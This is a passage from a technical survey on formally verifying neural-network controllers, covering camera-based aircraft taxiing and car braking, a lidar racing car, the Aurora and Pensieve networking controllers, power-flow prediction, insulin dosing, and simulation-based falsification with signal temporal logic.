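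The researchers divided the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each cell for all values of the latent variables. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. The undecided states on the runway are near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. From any position on the runway with a heading error of at most 10 degrees, the computed set of states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline. The set then stops changing, so the aircraft never leaves that region.

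This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. To test how well the generator covers the training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each one to the nearest generated image. This measure is useful for comparing generators, but it does not show that a real camera image would affect the controller in the same way as the nearest generated image. The training images also come from a single 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway.

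The set of "possible images" in the proof also depended partly on the researchers' judgement. In their first results, the generator often produced unnatural images near the edges of the latent range, so they narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was reasonable, and by their measure it hardly affected how well the generator covered the training images.

### Why a faster camera makes the proof harder

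Cai and colleagues made the analysis more precise by combining the aircraft's motion with the network and analysing two control periods at once. This reduced the final region near the centreline from 661 cells to 240. They then tried a harder problem, a car that must brake for a stationary vehicle. The car's state consists of its distance to the vehicle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 m/s. A grid divides these states into 10,000 cells. The controller receives a 32 × 32-pixel image 20 times a second.

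Analysing one control period at a time proved none of the cells safe, even those where the car is far from the obstacle and almost stationary. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves only 1.5 centimetres in a control period, but if it starts at the edge of its 60-centimetre cell, it can cross into the next one. As in the grid analysis of VerticalCAS, the verifier then assumes that the car could be anywhere in the new cell, so the computed set advances one cell per period and reaches the obstacle within about five seconds.

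The verifier proved 384 cells safe when it followed two periods at once, and 2,669 when it followed three. Simulation showed that 3,463 other cells were unsafe, which left 3,868 undecided. Slowing the controller to 10 commands a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, and slowing it to five cut the share to 3.5%. The verifier could prove more about the slower controllers, although they braked slightly worse.

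In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) instead let the taxiing controller respond continuously. In each cell they replaced the combined generator and controller with a linear function of the state plus a bounded error, so that CORA could compute the aircraft's motion.

The linear function has to be valid wherever the aircraft might go during a time step, but computing where it might go requires the function. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues therefore simulated random trajectories from the cell, drew an enlarged box around them, fitted the function there and computed the reachable set. If that set extended outside the box, they enlarged the box and tried again.

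The method is sound only if the error bound holds for every state and latent value in the box. An open-loop verifier can check this, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that existing tools had difficulty with the queries. Such queries became LinearizeNN, a VNN-COMP benchmark. The approach still depends on the generator that Katz and colleagues trained and assumes that the camera delivers images with no interval between them.

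### Better models of the camera

A latent variable in a GAN has no definite physical meaning, so we can't tell which weather or lighting a proof for latents between −0.8 and 0.8 covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) gave the latents physical meanings such as lighting. They trained their image model to reproduce each simulator frame from the state and the physical conditions under which the simulator rendered it.

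The table compares generated images with simulator frames not used to train the world models. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

| Task | Image model | Parameters | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN (small version) | 232,000 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.713 |
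| Braking, colour | GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.823 |

Akinwande and colleagues also built a stronger verification procedure, which works backwards from collisions as well as forwards from starting states. With the older GAN, it settled all 10,000 cells of the grey braking benchmark in 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. However, that GAN roughly matches the brightness of the scene but loses its structure, so these results apply to a car that receives poor images of the road.

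Most of the failures occur in states where no controller could stop the car before it reaches the obstacle. The plant's equations limit deceleration to 7.93 m/s², so a car travelling at v m/s needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. In about 32% of the state space, the obstacle is closer than that, and failures appeared in 34.6% of the cells.

The researchers used their own world model to verify the colour benchmark, but not the taxiing aircraft. To make verification feasible, they replaced the benchmark's attention-based perception network with a convolutional one. In 550 hours the procedure proved 4,677 cells safe, found failures in 3,498 and left 1,825 unresolved, nearly all of which it had not yet analysed.

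These proofs allow the conditions to change arbitrarily within their ranges from one frame to the next, so they cover both steady and rapidly changing conditions. But Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the model on simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee relates it to the camera it replaces.

### Computing the image from geometry

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid learned image models. Their method treats a picture as a few objects on a background, each of which moves or turns as the state changes. For a single object, each pixel is

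m × (object's colour) + (1 − m) ×,

where m is the fraction of the pixel that the object covers. In the toy camera, m is 1 − s for the left pixel and s for the right. For each object, an existing tool called DeepG finds linear upper and lower bounds on the pixels in terms of quantities such as a pole's angle. A modified version of the bound-propagation method CROWN then combines the objects and carries the bounds through the controller and the plant.

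They tested the method on three simulated tasks: a cart that balances a pole, a pendulum, and a two-link arm called Acrobot. The largest images were 100 × 100 in colour, giving the controller 30,000 inputs. Bounding such an image took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart-pole and 26.2 for Acrobot. The computed sets remained useful for several time steps, far fewer than the ARCH-COMP cart-pole benchmark requires. Larger images tended to give looser bounds, but each image size had its own controller, so the cause could be either the image size or the controller.

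The resulting sets are true over-approximations for any scene that follows these drawing rules, such as a simulated cart drawn as a rectangle. Shadows, skid marks and changing light on a runway break the rules. Estornell and colleagues consider the method well suited to simulation and say that real scenes would need further guarantees.

### Describing perception by its errors

A verifier can also avoid modelling images altogether and describe only how often the perception network is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet, the perception network of an experimental Boeing taxiing system. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, well beyond the size of the taxiing networks above. The researchers ran it on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and grouped the true and estimated headings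 into three classes:

| True class | Read as 0 | Read as 1 | Read as 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the closed-loop model, these percentages replace both the camera and the network. At each step the model draws an estimated heading from the row for the true heading, and draws an estimated distance from the centreline in the same way. The controller then acts on the two estimates. The probabilistic model checker PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft ever moves more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees from it. The size of the model depends only on the number of classes, so a larger network does not make the model larger.

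The table also shows the risk of relying on measured frequencies. TaxiNet never read class 1 as class 2 in 2,101 images, so the basic model assigns this error zero probability. But at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities.

They added a run-time guard that checks each image against rules extracted from the network. About 82% of the images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it stops or switches to a safe mode. If each image independently has a 17.9% chance of failing, the chance of three failures in a row is about 0.6%.

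Assuming that errors are independent from one image to the next is a strong assumption for a camera, since a shadow that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Suppose a network misreads 10% of images in bright light and 60% in the dark, and half of all taxi runs are in the dark. A model that pools the images and treats errors as independent has an error rate of 35% and predicts three errors in a row 4.3% of the time. If errors are independent only within each lighting condition, the actual figure is 10.9% over all runs and 21.6% in the dark.

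*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) addresses this problem by dividing the Boeing images into bright and dark sets and building a separate table of probabilities for each. Images taken in the same light may still depend on one another. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that the images are representative and that conditions do not drift over time, so their probabilities may not hold at another airport or in another season.

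### Assuming the worst possible errors

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes only that each estimate is within a fixed distance of the truth, so the errors can be as harmful as that bound allows at every moment. For example, a constant 10-degree error in the aircraft's estimated heading makes it settle 5.9 metres from the centreline, where the steering law's two terms cancel.

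Hamilton–Jacobi analysis computes a value V(x, t) for each state x and time t. For the aircraft, V is the smallest margin to the runway's edge that errors could produce between t and the end of the run. If V is positive, the aircraft is safe. The solver starts at the final time, when V is the current margin, and works backwards on a grid of states. At each point it uses the errors that reduce V fastest.

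To choose realistic bounds, Lin and colleagues measured the errors of a perception network on simulated runway images. They used the same steering law as Katz and colleagues, rounded and converted to radians. An aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the bounds cover up to 99.68% of the measured errors. When the bounds cover 99.7%, the worst errors can make it leave the runway, although some other settings of the steering law remain safe.

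The proof does not cover the remaining 0.32% of errors, and some of them would probably occur in ordinary use. A single large error would not necessarily cause a failure, because the proof already allows for harmful errors at every moment. The error bounds come from simulated images, so real errors could be larger.

Lin and colleagues compared their method with the set-based tool NNV on a simulated rover with a neural-network controller. Over horizons of 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as theirs, and the gap mostly grew with the horizon. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took 27 seconds on a graphics processor. But a grid solver only approximates V and, unlike a set-based tool, does not bound its own error. It also needs a grid over every state variable, which is manageable for the rover's three variables but not for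 the 12 of the ARCH-COMP quadrotor.

### The racing car

In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified controllers and then used them to drive a one-tenth-scale car on a physical track. The car follows a square circuit of hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s. Its only sensor is a laser scanner, or lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of up to 1,081 rays.

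In a hallway with flat walls, each laser reading can be calculated exactly. If a wall is d metres away and the ray makes an angle a with the shortest line to it, the reading is d/cos a. The verifier must allow for uncertainty in the car's heading, which matters most for rays nearly parallel to a wall. With d = 1 and an uncertainty of one degree either way, the reading at a = 0 changes by less than a millimetre, but the reading at a = 75 degrees can be anywhere from 3.63 to 4.13 metres. Near a corner, it may also be uncertain which of up to four walls a ray hits, and the verifier must analyse each possibility separately.

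The researchers used two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, to train networks with two hidden layers. The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip in the middle of the hallway. It must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take one corner.

Verisig, the tool that translates a network into a hybrid system, proved this for seven of the twelve controllers that use 21 rays. It had to divide the strip into pieces 0.2 or 0.5 centimetres wide, and each piece took between one and two and a half hours on average. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of that time, and analysing the models of the car and scanner took most of the rest. Verisig verified one controller with 41 rays on 98 of 100 pieces, and could not verify any controller with 61 rays.

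### What happened on the track

The hallway had the same dimensions as the model but contained reflective surfaces. Ivanov and colleagues drove each 21-ray controller ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The results are grouped below by training algorithm and verdict.

| Training | Verdict | Controllers | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
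|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | proved | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | not proved | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | proved | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | not proved | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the surfaces covered, the proved controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the unproved ones in 90%. This is almost no difference, although Ivanov and colleagues describe verification as strongly correlated with safe behaviour in this setting. The unproved controllers may have been harder to analyse rather than less safe.

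With the surfaces uncovered, controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 90% of runs, compared with 37% for those trained with DDPG. The two verified DDPG controllers did worse than most of the unverified ones, and one of them crashed in every run.

The researchers traced the crashes to the scanner. A reflective surface can deflect a laser ray so that it never returns, and the scanner then registers no obstacle in that direction. Several missing rays look like a gap in the wall. The model did not include such faults, so the proofs did not cover them. Even with most reflective surfaces covered, some rays still failed, and the researchers attribute the remaining crashes to these failures.

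Simulation supports this explanation. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five random rays around the corner, the DDPG controller that had crashed in every uncovered run was safe in only 24% of simulated runs. Another DDPG controller was safe in 51%, and two TD3 controllers in 75% and 83%. Once they knew about the fault, they could easily reproduce it, but they could not train a controller that withstood it.

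The taxiing and braking proofs that rely on learned image models have not been tested in the same way, because their images come from simulators. Akinwande and colleagues cite 2026 work by Isaac Ward and others in which failures found in a world model carried over to a real system. This result is encouraging for the use of such models to find failures, which requires only that the model's failures be realistic. A proof also requires that the model include every real failure. The racing car's laser model did not meet that requirement, because it was accurate for rays that returned but left out the possibility that some would not.

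One remedy is to model the missing rays. If any five of the 21 rays can be missing, there are 20,349 combinations at each of the 70 control periods in a run, so the verifier needs a compact representation of them. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the missing rays as adversarial noise added to an ideal scan and compares modelled scans with real ones taken from the same position.

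## Controllers of computer networks, power grids and insulin doses

A neural network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the Internet controls a process with no equation of motion. Delays and losses depend on the routers along the path and on every other computer using those routers, and the sender can measure only what happens to its own packets. There is also no obvious forbidden region, so engineers instead specify progress, such as eventually sending faster when the path is clear, or a response in the right direction when conditions change.

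### The Aurora congestion controller

If computers send more data than a path can carry, routers first queue the packets and then drop them. Each sender therefore needs a congestion controller to adjust its rate. *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced Aurora, a neural-network controller for this task. The network receives three measurements for each of its last ten decisions:

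- the latency gradient, which indicates whether delays are rising or falling
- the latency ratio, which is the current delay divided by the shortest delay so far
- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which packets leave divided by the rate at which they arrive

Both ratios are at least 1, and a sending ratio of 2 means packets arrive at half the rate they are sent. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

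Aurora was trained on a much simpler network than the Internet, with one sender, one receiver and one link (*Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, 2024). Its sending rate at the start of each run was 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity, so congestion was mostly low. Good results in training are therefore weak evidence that Aurora will perform well on a congested path.

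### Copying the network

In *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) checked Aurora with whiRL, a tool that uses bounded model checking to search for violations within a fixed number of steps, k. The original network has tanh activations, which their solver did not support, so they trained a version with 48 ReLUs that earned similar rewards.

Each state x is one complete input to the network. The tool makes k copies of the network, one for each decision, and links them with a transition rule T. For Aurora, the rule requires each copy's history to match the previous copy's history, shifted by one place. The solver can choose the newest measurements freely, within their bounds. If I describes the starting states and B the bad ones, the solver searches for states that satisfy

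I(x1), T(x1, x2), …, T(xk−1, xk), and at least one of B(x1), …, B(xk).

Any solution is a bad run. This handles safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. A finite run cannot violate one, because the good event might still come later. The solver therefore searches for a run that contains no good state and returns to one of its earlier states, because the system could repeat that cycle forever.

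The verifier can choose new measurements freely instead of deriving them from the plant's equations, as if an adversary controlled the rest of the Internet. This over-approximates the network's behavior, so a proof covers any competing traffic, but a counterexample may require measurements that no real network would produce.

The computation required grows quickly with k. Eight copies of Aurora contain 384 ReLUs, more than an ACAS Xu network does. An earlier workshop paper by Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, had checked only runs and cycles of the shortest possible length.

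### Induction for runs of any length

A search that finds no cycles of up to ten steps does not rule out an eleven-step cycle or an infinite run that never returns to exactly the same state. Such runs are possible because the measurements are continuous.

Suppose a simpler controller receives only the last two sending ratios, r1 followed by r2, and outputs

u = r1 − r2 − 0.3.

Suppose every ratio lies between 2 and 3 under heavy loss. The controller should eventually slow down (u < 0). It fails to slow down at a given decision only if the ratio has just fallen by at least 0.3. A ratio that keeps falling never returns to an earlier value, so a search for bad cycles finds none of any length. However, no finite number of these searches proves the property.

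Induction instead checks whether k failures can occur in a row, starting from any state and without requiring a cycle. Three are possible, for example when the ratio goes from 3 to 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1. Four would require a total fall of 1.2, which is more than the distance between 3 and 2. The controller therefore slows down at least once in every four decisions, however long the run. The proof depends on the linked histories, because a solver that could choose each pair of ratios independently could repeat the pair (3, 2) forever.

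Amir, Schapira and Katz added this method, called k-induction, to whiRL in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their tool alternates between the two searches and increases k until it finds a real violation, completes a proof or runs out of time. If the induction search finds k failures in a row that begin in a state the system may never reach, the result is inconclusive.

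To prove a safety property by induction, the solver first shows that no bad state occurs within k steps of a starting state. It then shows that k consecutive safe states are never followed by a bad one.

### What the solvers found about Aurora

In the table below, "clear path" means that delays are steady and within 1% of their minimum, and that packets arrive as fast as they leave. "Heavy loss" means the same short delays but a sending ratio of at least 2, which can happen when routers have little room to queue packets and drop them. The bounded searches are from Eliyahu and colleagues, and the induction results are from Amir and colleagues.

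| Requirement | Bounded search | Time | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear path: the rate eventually changes | no violation up to k = 10 | seconds | – |
| Clear path: the rate eventually rises | violated at k = 2 | seconds | proved at k = 2 in seconds |
| Heavy loss: the rate falls immediately | violated at k = 1 | seconds | – |
| Heavy loss: the rate eventually falls | no violation up to k = 8 | hours for k = 7 and 8 | proved at k = 5 in about 4.5 hours |

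The last row shows the advantage of induction. The bounded search timed out after 24 hours at k = 9, and even a complete answer would have covered only cycles of that length. The induction proof needs five copies and covers infinite runs. It also shows that, under heavy loss, Aurora must lower its rate at least once in any five consecutive decisions.

The two results in the second row contradict each other if they concern the same network and conditions. In the counterexample, Aurora keeps lowering its rate on a clear path until it reaches the minimum and stays there. The induction proof rules out even two consecutive decisions without an increase. Katz and Schapira worked on both papers, but neither paper explains the difference. The two teams may have tested separately trained networks.

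Another experiment by Amir and colleagues makes this explanation plausible. They trained several Aurora networks on the same data until all earned similar rewards, then searched for the conditions under which each might fail to slow down under heavy loss. Outside the training conditions, the networks behaved differently from one another. Some failed only if the highest sending ratio in the history was at least twice the lowest, while for others failure depended on the ratios' absolute values.

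Eliyahu and colleagues caution that they tested modified systems and that designers can add rules to override a network's bad decisions. The results therefore do not evaluate any deployed product.

### Choosing video quality and scheduling jobs

Pensieve is a neural network that chooses the quality of streamed video. Before each four-second segment, it selects one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. Its 25 inputs include recent download times, recent throughput and the amount of video waiting in the viewer's buffer. If the bitrate is too high, the buffer empties and playback stops.

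Another input is the number of segments left to download. This number falls at every step, so no state can repeat and a search for cycles would find none. Eliyahu and colleagues instead searched for k undesirable choices in a row, with k from 2 to 8. The searches took between a few seconds and about an hour.

Pensieve failed when downloads were fast. For every k, the solver found a short video for which the network always requested the lowest quality, although each segment downloaded faster than it played. The longest of these videos lasted 36 seconds. When downloads were slow and the buffer was nearly empty, the solver found no run in which Pensieve kept choosing a higher quality. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that this difference arose because the training reward heavily penalised interruptions.

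Amir and colleagues then used induction with k = 1 to prove that the network never selects the highest bitrate when downloads are slow. The proof took about 20 minutes and covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds, but not the times between those steps. It also does not rule out the second-highest bitrate, which may still be too high for a slow connection.

The same researchers studied DeepRM, which assigns processors and memory to jobs in a computing cluster. The plant is a queue and a table of free resources. Eliyahu and colleagues found states in which DeepRM tried to start a job when no resources were free. Amir and colleagues showed that this error was not rare by proving, in seconds, that the network ranks starting the second job above waiting whenever the queue contains five identical jobs, whatever resources are in use.

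### Monotonicity and robustness

Another way to specify good behaviour is to compare two situations. If throughput rises and nothing else changes, Pensieve should not choose a much lower bitrate. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, write such properties as

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d for every allowed x and s,

where π is the controller, x is its input, s is a small change and f compares the two commands. For monotonicity, s increases only selected inputs and f measures movement in the wrong direction. For robustness, s can change every input slightly and f measures the size of the response.

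The verifier again copies the network, but the two copies represent alternative situations at the same moment instead of successive decisions. Pensieve selects the bitrate with the highest score, so the researchers split each property into pairs of choices. For the throughput property, they count a drop of three or more levels as a violation. With six bitrates there are six such pairs, and for each the solver looks for inputs that produce both choices. If no pair has such inputs, the property holds.

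The size of the input region strongly affected the results. For a version of Aurora with nine inputs, Zangooei and colleagues tested whether small changes in the measurements could turn a clear increase in the sending rate into a clear decrease. Gurobi, Marabou and α,β-CROWN all proved this robustness property and two monotonicity properties when each input was limited to the middle 70% of its range. Over the full ranges, Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, found violations of all three properties, while the other two solvers timed out after ten minutes.

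The proofs covered 70% of the input region's width in each of nine dimensions, which is only 4% of its volume. They left out the other 96% of possible inputs, including all the states in which violations occurred.

Zangooei and colleagues also found a severe violation in CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded network, changing its inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one group's allocation from 3 units to 29. Measurement noise could easily change the inputs by that much.

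Making the network smaller can help verification. Two versions of Pensieve, with about 103,000 and 27,000 parameters, achieved nearly identical rewards, but verifying the smaller one produced about 45% fewer unknown results. However, a network that always gives the same command satisfies every monotonicity and robustness property, so engineers have to measure performance separately.

### The NN4Sys benchmark

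Ladner and colleagues describe NN4Sys, a benchmark of neural networks for computer systems in the verification competition VNN-COMP. Five of its eleven networks select video bitrates, two locate records in a database, and four estimate how many records a database query will return.

Some specifications for the bitrate networks limit the prediction error, and others require monotonicity. All are open-loop properties. The whole benchmark has 194 instances, with an average time limit of about 111 seconds, and its largest network has 37 million parameters. Ten of the thirteen tools entered it in 2026, including NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA. The α,β-CROWN team and researchers at Northeastern University proposed the benchmark, so it is not an independent test of α,β-CROWN.

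### Training congestion controllers with verification

Longer training may not remove the violations. Eliyahu and colleagues checked Aurora throughout seven rounds of training. It satisfied the same requirements after the first round as after the last, and it never satisfied the others. In tests by Zangooei and colleagues, Pensieve improved more gradually, but further training also broke some properties that the solvers had proved earlier.

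A more direct approach is to include the requirements in training. In *C3: Learning Congestion Controllers with Formal Certificates* (2024), Chenxi Yang, Divyanshu Saxena and colleagues use abstract interpretation during training to bound the controller's behaviour over sets of inputs. The reward depends partly on how well the worst case within those bounds meets the requirements. CT-BaB also trains on computed bounds. The researchers report that C3's controllers adapt to different networks and are more reliable in the worst case than earlier learned controllers.

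These certificates bound performance and robustness. They are not Lyapunov functions or barrier certificates, and do not by themselves prove that the closed loop is stable.

*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) describes a method that first adjusts the reward to discourage violations. When few violations occur during training but the verifier can still find them, the method generates a few counterexamples and adds them to the training data. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot correct a mistake that never occurs in training.

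### Operating points for a power grid

Power-grid operators must decide how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without breaking physical or safety limits. This optimisation problem is called AC optimal power flow. Solving it repeatedly takes time, so researchers train neural networks to predict the solution from the demand at each location.

The VNN-COMP benchmark ml4acopf tests such networks. They are not feedback controllers: each one predicts a single operating point, and the benchmark does not model how the grid changes afterwards. The plant therefore appears as algebraic equations instead of differential ones. According to Ladner and colleagues, the benchmark checks four families of constraints:

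- **Power balance.** At each junction, or bus, the net power must equal the total flow in the connected lines.
- **Thermal limits.** No line may carry more power than it can tolerate.
- **Generation limits.** Each generator's active and reactive power must stay within its range. (Reactive power flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work.)
- **Voltage limits.** The voltage at each bus must stay within its range.

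The first two families involve trigonometry, because the flow in a line depends on the angle between the alternating voltages at its ends. For a line without losses, the flow is

P = B V1 V2 sin(θ1 − θ2),

where B depends on the line, V1 and V2 are the voltages and θ1 and θ2 are their angles. Take B = 10, both voltages equal to 1 and a thermal limit of 1.1, all in scaled units. If the network predicts an angle difference of 0.1 radians, the flow is 0.998 and the line is safe. If a change in demand moves the prediction to 0.12, the flow is 1.197, which is 0.097 over the limit.

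The competition's original specification language could not express sines and cosines, so the designers built the equations into the network. The first part, which contains only ReLUs and weighted sums, predicts the operating point. The second part uses sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids to calculate by how much that prediction violates each constraint. The verifier then only has to show that the final outputs stay below a threshold. This is the same idea as joining a controller, a plant and a Lyapunov function into one network.

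Each specification covers a range of demands around one that has a valid solution. The property permits small violations because the predictions are approximate. If the predicted power does not balance, for example, the prediction describes a state that the grid cannot be in, and other equipment or a further calculation has to correct it. The designers also chose thresholds for which a simple gradient search found no counterexample, so the number of proofs on this benchmark does not measure how often such networks are reliable.

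The 2026 version has nine networks with up to 680,000 parameters and 402 inputs. It contains 69 instances, with an average time limit of ten minutes. Nine of the thirteen tools entered, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. Bright and nnenum, which are designed for ReLU networks, did not enter.

### Insulin dosing

An artificial pancreas measures the glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and adjusts an insulin pump. Too little insulin leaves glucose too high, and too much can lower it dangerously. An ordinary pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so the controller must predict the effect of each dose.

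Differential equations for this process exist. In a standard simplified model, glucose G follows

dG/dt = −(p + X)G + pG0,

where G0 is the resting level, p is the rate at which glucose returns to it without extra insulin, and X is the delayed effect of insulin. However, the parameters vary between people and from day to day, and meals can occur without warning.

In *Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (2018), Souradeep Dutta, Taisa Kushner and Sriram Sankaranarayanan learned their model of the patient from data instead. Their networks predict future glucose from past glucose and insulin. One network predicts the average outcome, and others predict high and low quantiles, which are levels that glucose should exceed with a chosen probability. A separate model predictive controller chooses the insulin dose.

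That controller encodes the ReLU networks as a mixed-integer program, much as a verifier would, but the solver looks for a dose instead of a counterexample. The dose must keep the average prediction near its target and the high and low predictions within safe limits. The researchers evaluated the method on 40 nights of data from each of 17 patients and on virtual patients from a diabetes simulator. The protection is statistical and depends on how well the predicted quantiles match the patient's future glucose. Solving the program exactly does not correct a poor prediction.

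Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Marc Breton examined that weakness in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (2020). They tested whether more insulin always lowers the predicted glucose when the other inputs stay the same. The equation above implies this property for any positive glucose level, since a larger X makes glucose fall faster. They propagated ranges through networks trained on real patient data and found that standard training produced models that predicted accurately but violated the property.

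A glucose model can easily learn from patient data that insulin raises glucose, because people take insulin when they eat and a large dose often precedes a rise caused by the meal. A controller that relied on such a model might give less insulin when glucose is high, or more when it is low. Kushner and colleagues trained models in which more insulin lowers predicted glucose, with little loss of accuracy. This removes one dangerous error from the model, but it does not prove that the patient's glucose stays within a safe range.

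### What has to change for a new process

The methods for analysing the neural network itself carry over to these controllers almost unchanged. A solver handles a ReLU the same way whether the input is an aircraft's speed or a packet's delay, and it can use the same constraints to compare two copies of a bitrate selector or a glucose model. The main adjustments are technical, such as adding support for sine functions or for choosing the highest score.

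The plant model does not transfer. For Aurora, allowing any new measurement is enough to prove how the controller reacts, but not that it uses a link efficiently or shares it fairly with other senders. Those properties need a model of the link. A basic one is not difficult to write: if q is the queue, s the amount of data arriving and c the amount the link can carry in one step, then

q⁺ = max(0, q + s − c),

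which is itself a ReLU. The harder part is to bound the capacity and the competing traffic realistically.

For power grids, the steady-state equations are well established, but verifying a feedback controller would also require equations for how generators respond to disturbances. Insulin dosing has the least certain plant model. A new patient may need new parameters or a newly trained network, and even a model that predicts the correct direction of the response to insulin can get its size wrong.

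## Searching simulations for failures and combining the search with proof

Falsification, the search for a simulated run that violates a specification, needs a simulator but no explicit equations, so engineers can use it when the plant is too complicated for a verifier, for example when a car uses a camera to drive through traffic. Because a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists, researchers have combined falsification with proof in several ways.

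### A pedestrian between parked cars

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) tests a simulated car that uses the neural network SqueezeDet to find vehicles and pedestrians in its camera images. A short hand-written program estimates where these objects are and where they are heading. If the program predicts a collision, it brakes the car as hard as possible, and it also steers away if the collision is close.

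The car drives down a one-way street lined with parked cars. A pedestrian steps out from between two of them, crosses in front of the car, then turns round and walks back. Sixteen parameters define each test: the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, whether there is fog, the starting positions of the car and one other vehicle, and the pedestrian's walking speed.

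Unlike the many attacks on image networks that change individual pixels, these tests change the scene, so each failure corresponds to a situation that could arise on a street. They also run the whole control loop, because a misread image does not always cause an accident. In one run the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it. The researchers then kept the colours and models the same, searched over the positions and the walking speed, and found a run in which the car drove into the back of that vehicle.

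### Measuring how close a run comes to failure

A search needs to know which passing runs came closest to failing. Tuncali and colleagues get this information from signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. An STL formula combines conditions such as "speed ≤ 30" with "and", "or" and "not", and with the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", which can carry time limits. Every run has a robustness value for a given formula. The value is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. In the simplest version, the rules are:

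- f ≥ c has robustness f − c.
- "Not A" has the robustness of A with its sign reversed.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" the larger.
- "Always A" has the lowest value that A takes during the time interval, and "eventually A" the highest.

Tuncali and colleagues define the first value slightly differently, as the distance to the nearest point where the condition changes between true and false.

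The cruise control benchmark, which four tools have proved safe, makes a simple example. Its specification in STL is

always, from 0 to 5 seconds: x_lead − x_ego − (10 + 1.4 v_ego) ≥ 0.

The robustness of a run is therefore the minimum over time of the actual gap minus the safe gap. In the worst starting state, the lead car is at 90 metres and the ego car at 11, so the actual gap is 79 metres. The safe gap at the ego car's speed of 30.2 m/s is 52.28 metres. Any run from this state has a robustness of at most the difference, 26.72 metres, because the minimum includes the starting moment.

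Suppose the ego car receives a constant acceleration command while the lead car brakes. From the worst starting state, commands of 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s² give robustness values of about 15.5, 7.3 and −0.9 metres. A true-or-false check would rate the first two runs equally, but their robustness values show that the second is closer to failure, so the search should try stronger acceleration.

This guidance can fail when a formula combines quantities with different scales. Suppose the specification also limits the ego car's acceleration to 3 m/s². At the start, the acceleration condition has a value of 3 and the gap condition a value of at least 26.72, so the combined value, which is the minimum of the two, is 3. A search that minimises the combined value gets no information about the gap until the gap condition's value is smaller than the acceleration condition's. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues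 (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, warn that optimisers can perform much worse on such composite specifications.

### Covering arrays and simulated annealing

Colours and car models have no natural order, so an optimiser cannot move gradually from one to the next. Tuncali and colleagues handle them with a covering array, a short list of tests that includes every combination of values for any two parameters. For three yes-or-no parameters, such as fog, a white car and a pedestrian in white, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

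| Test | Fog | White car | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
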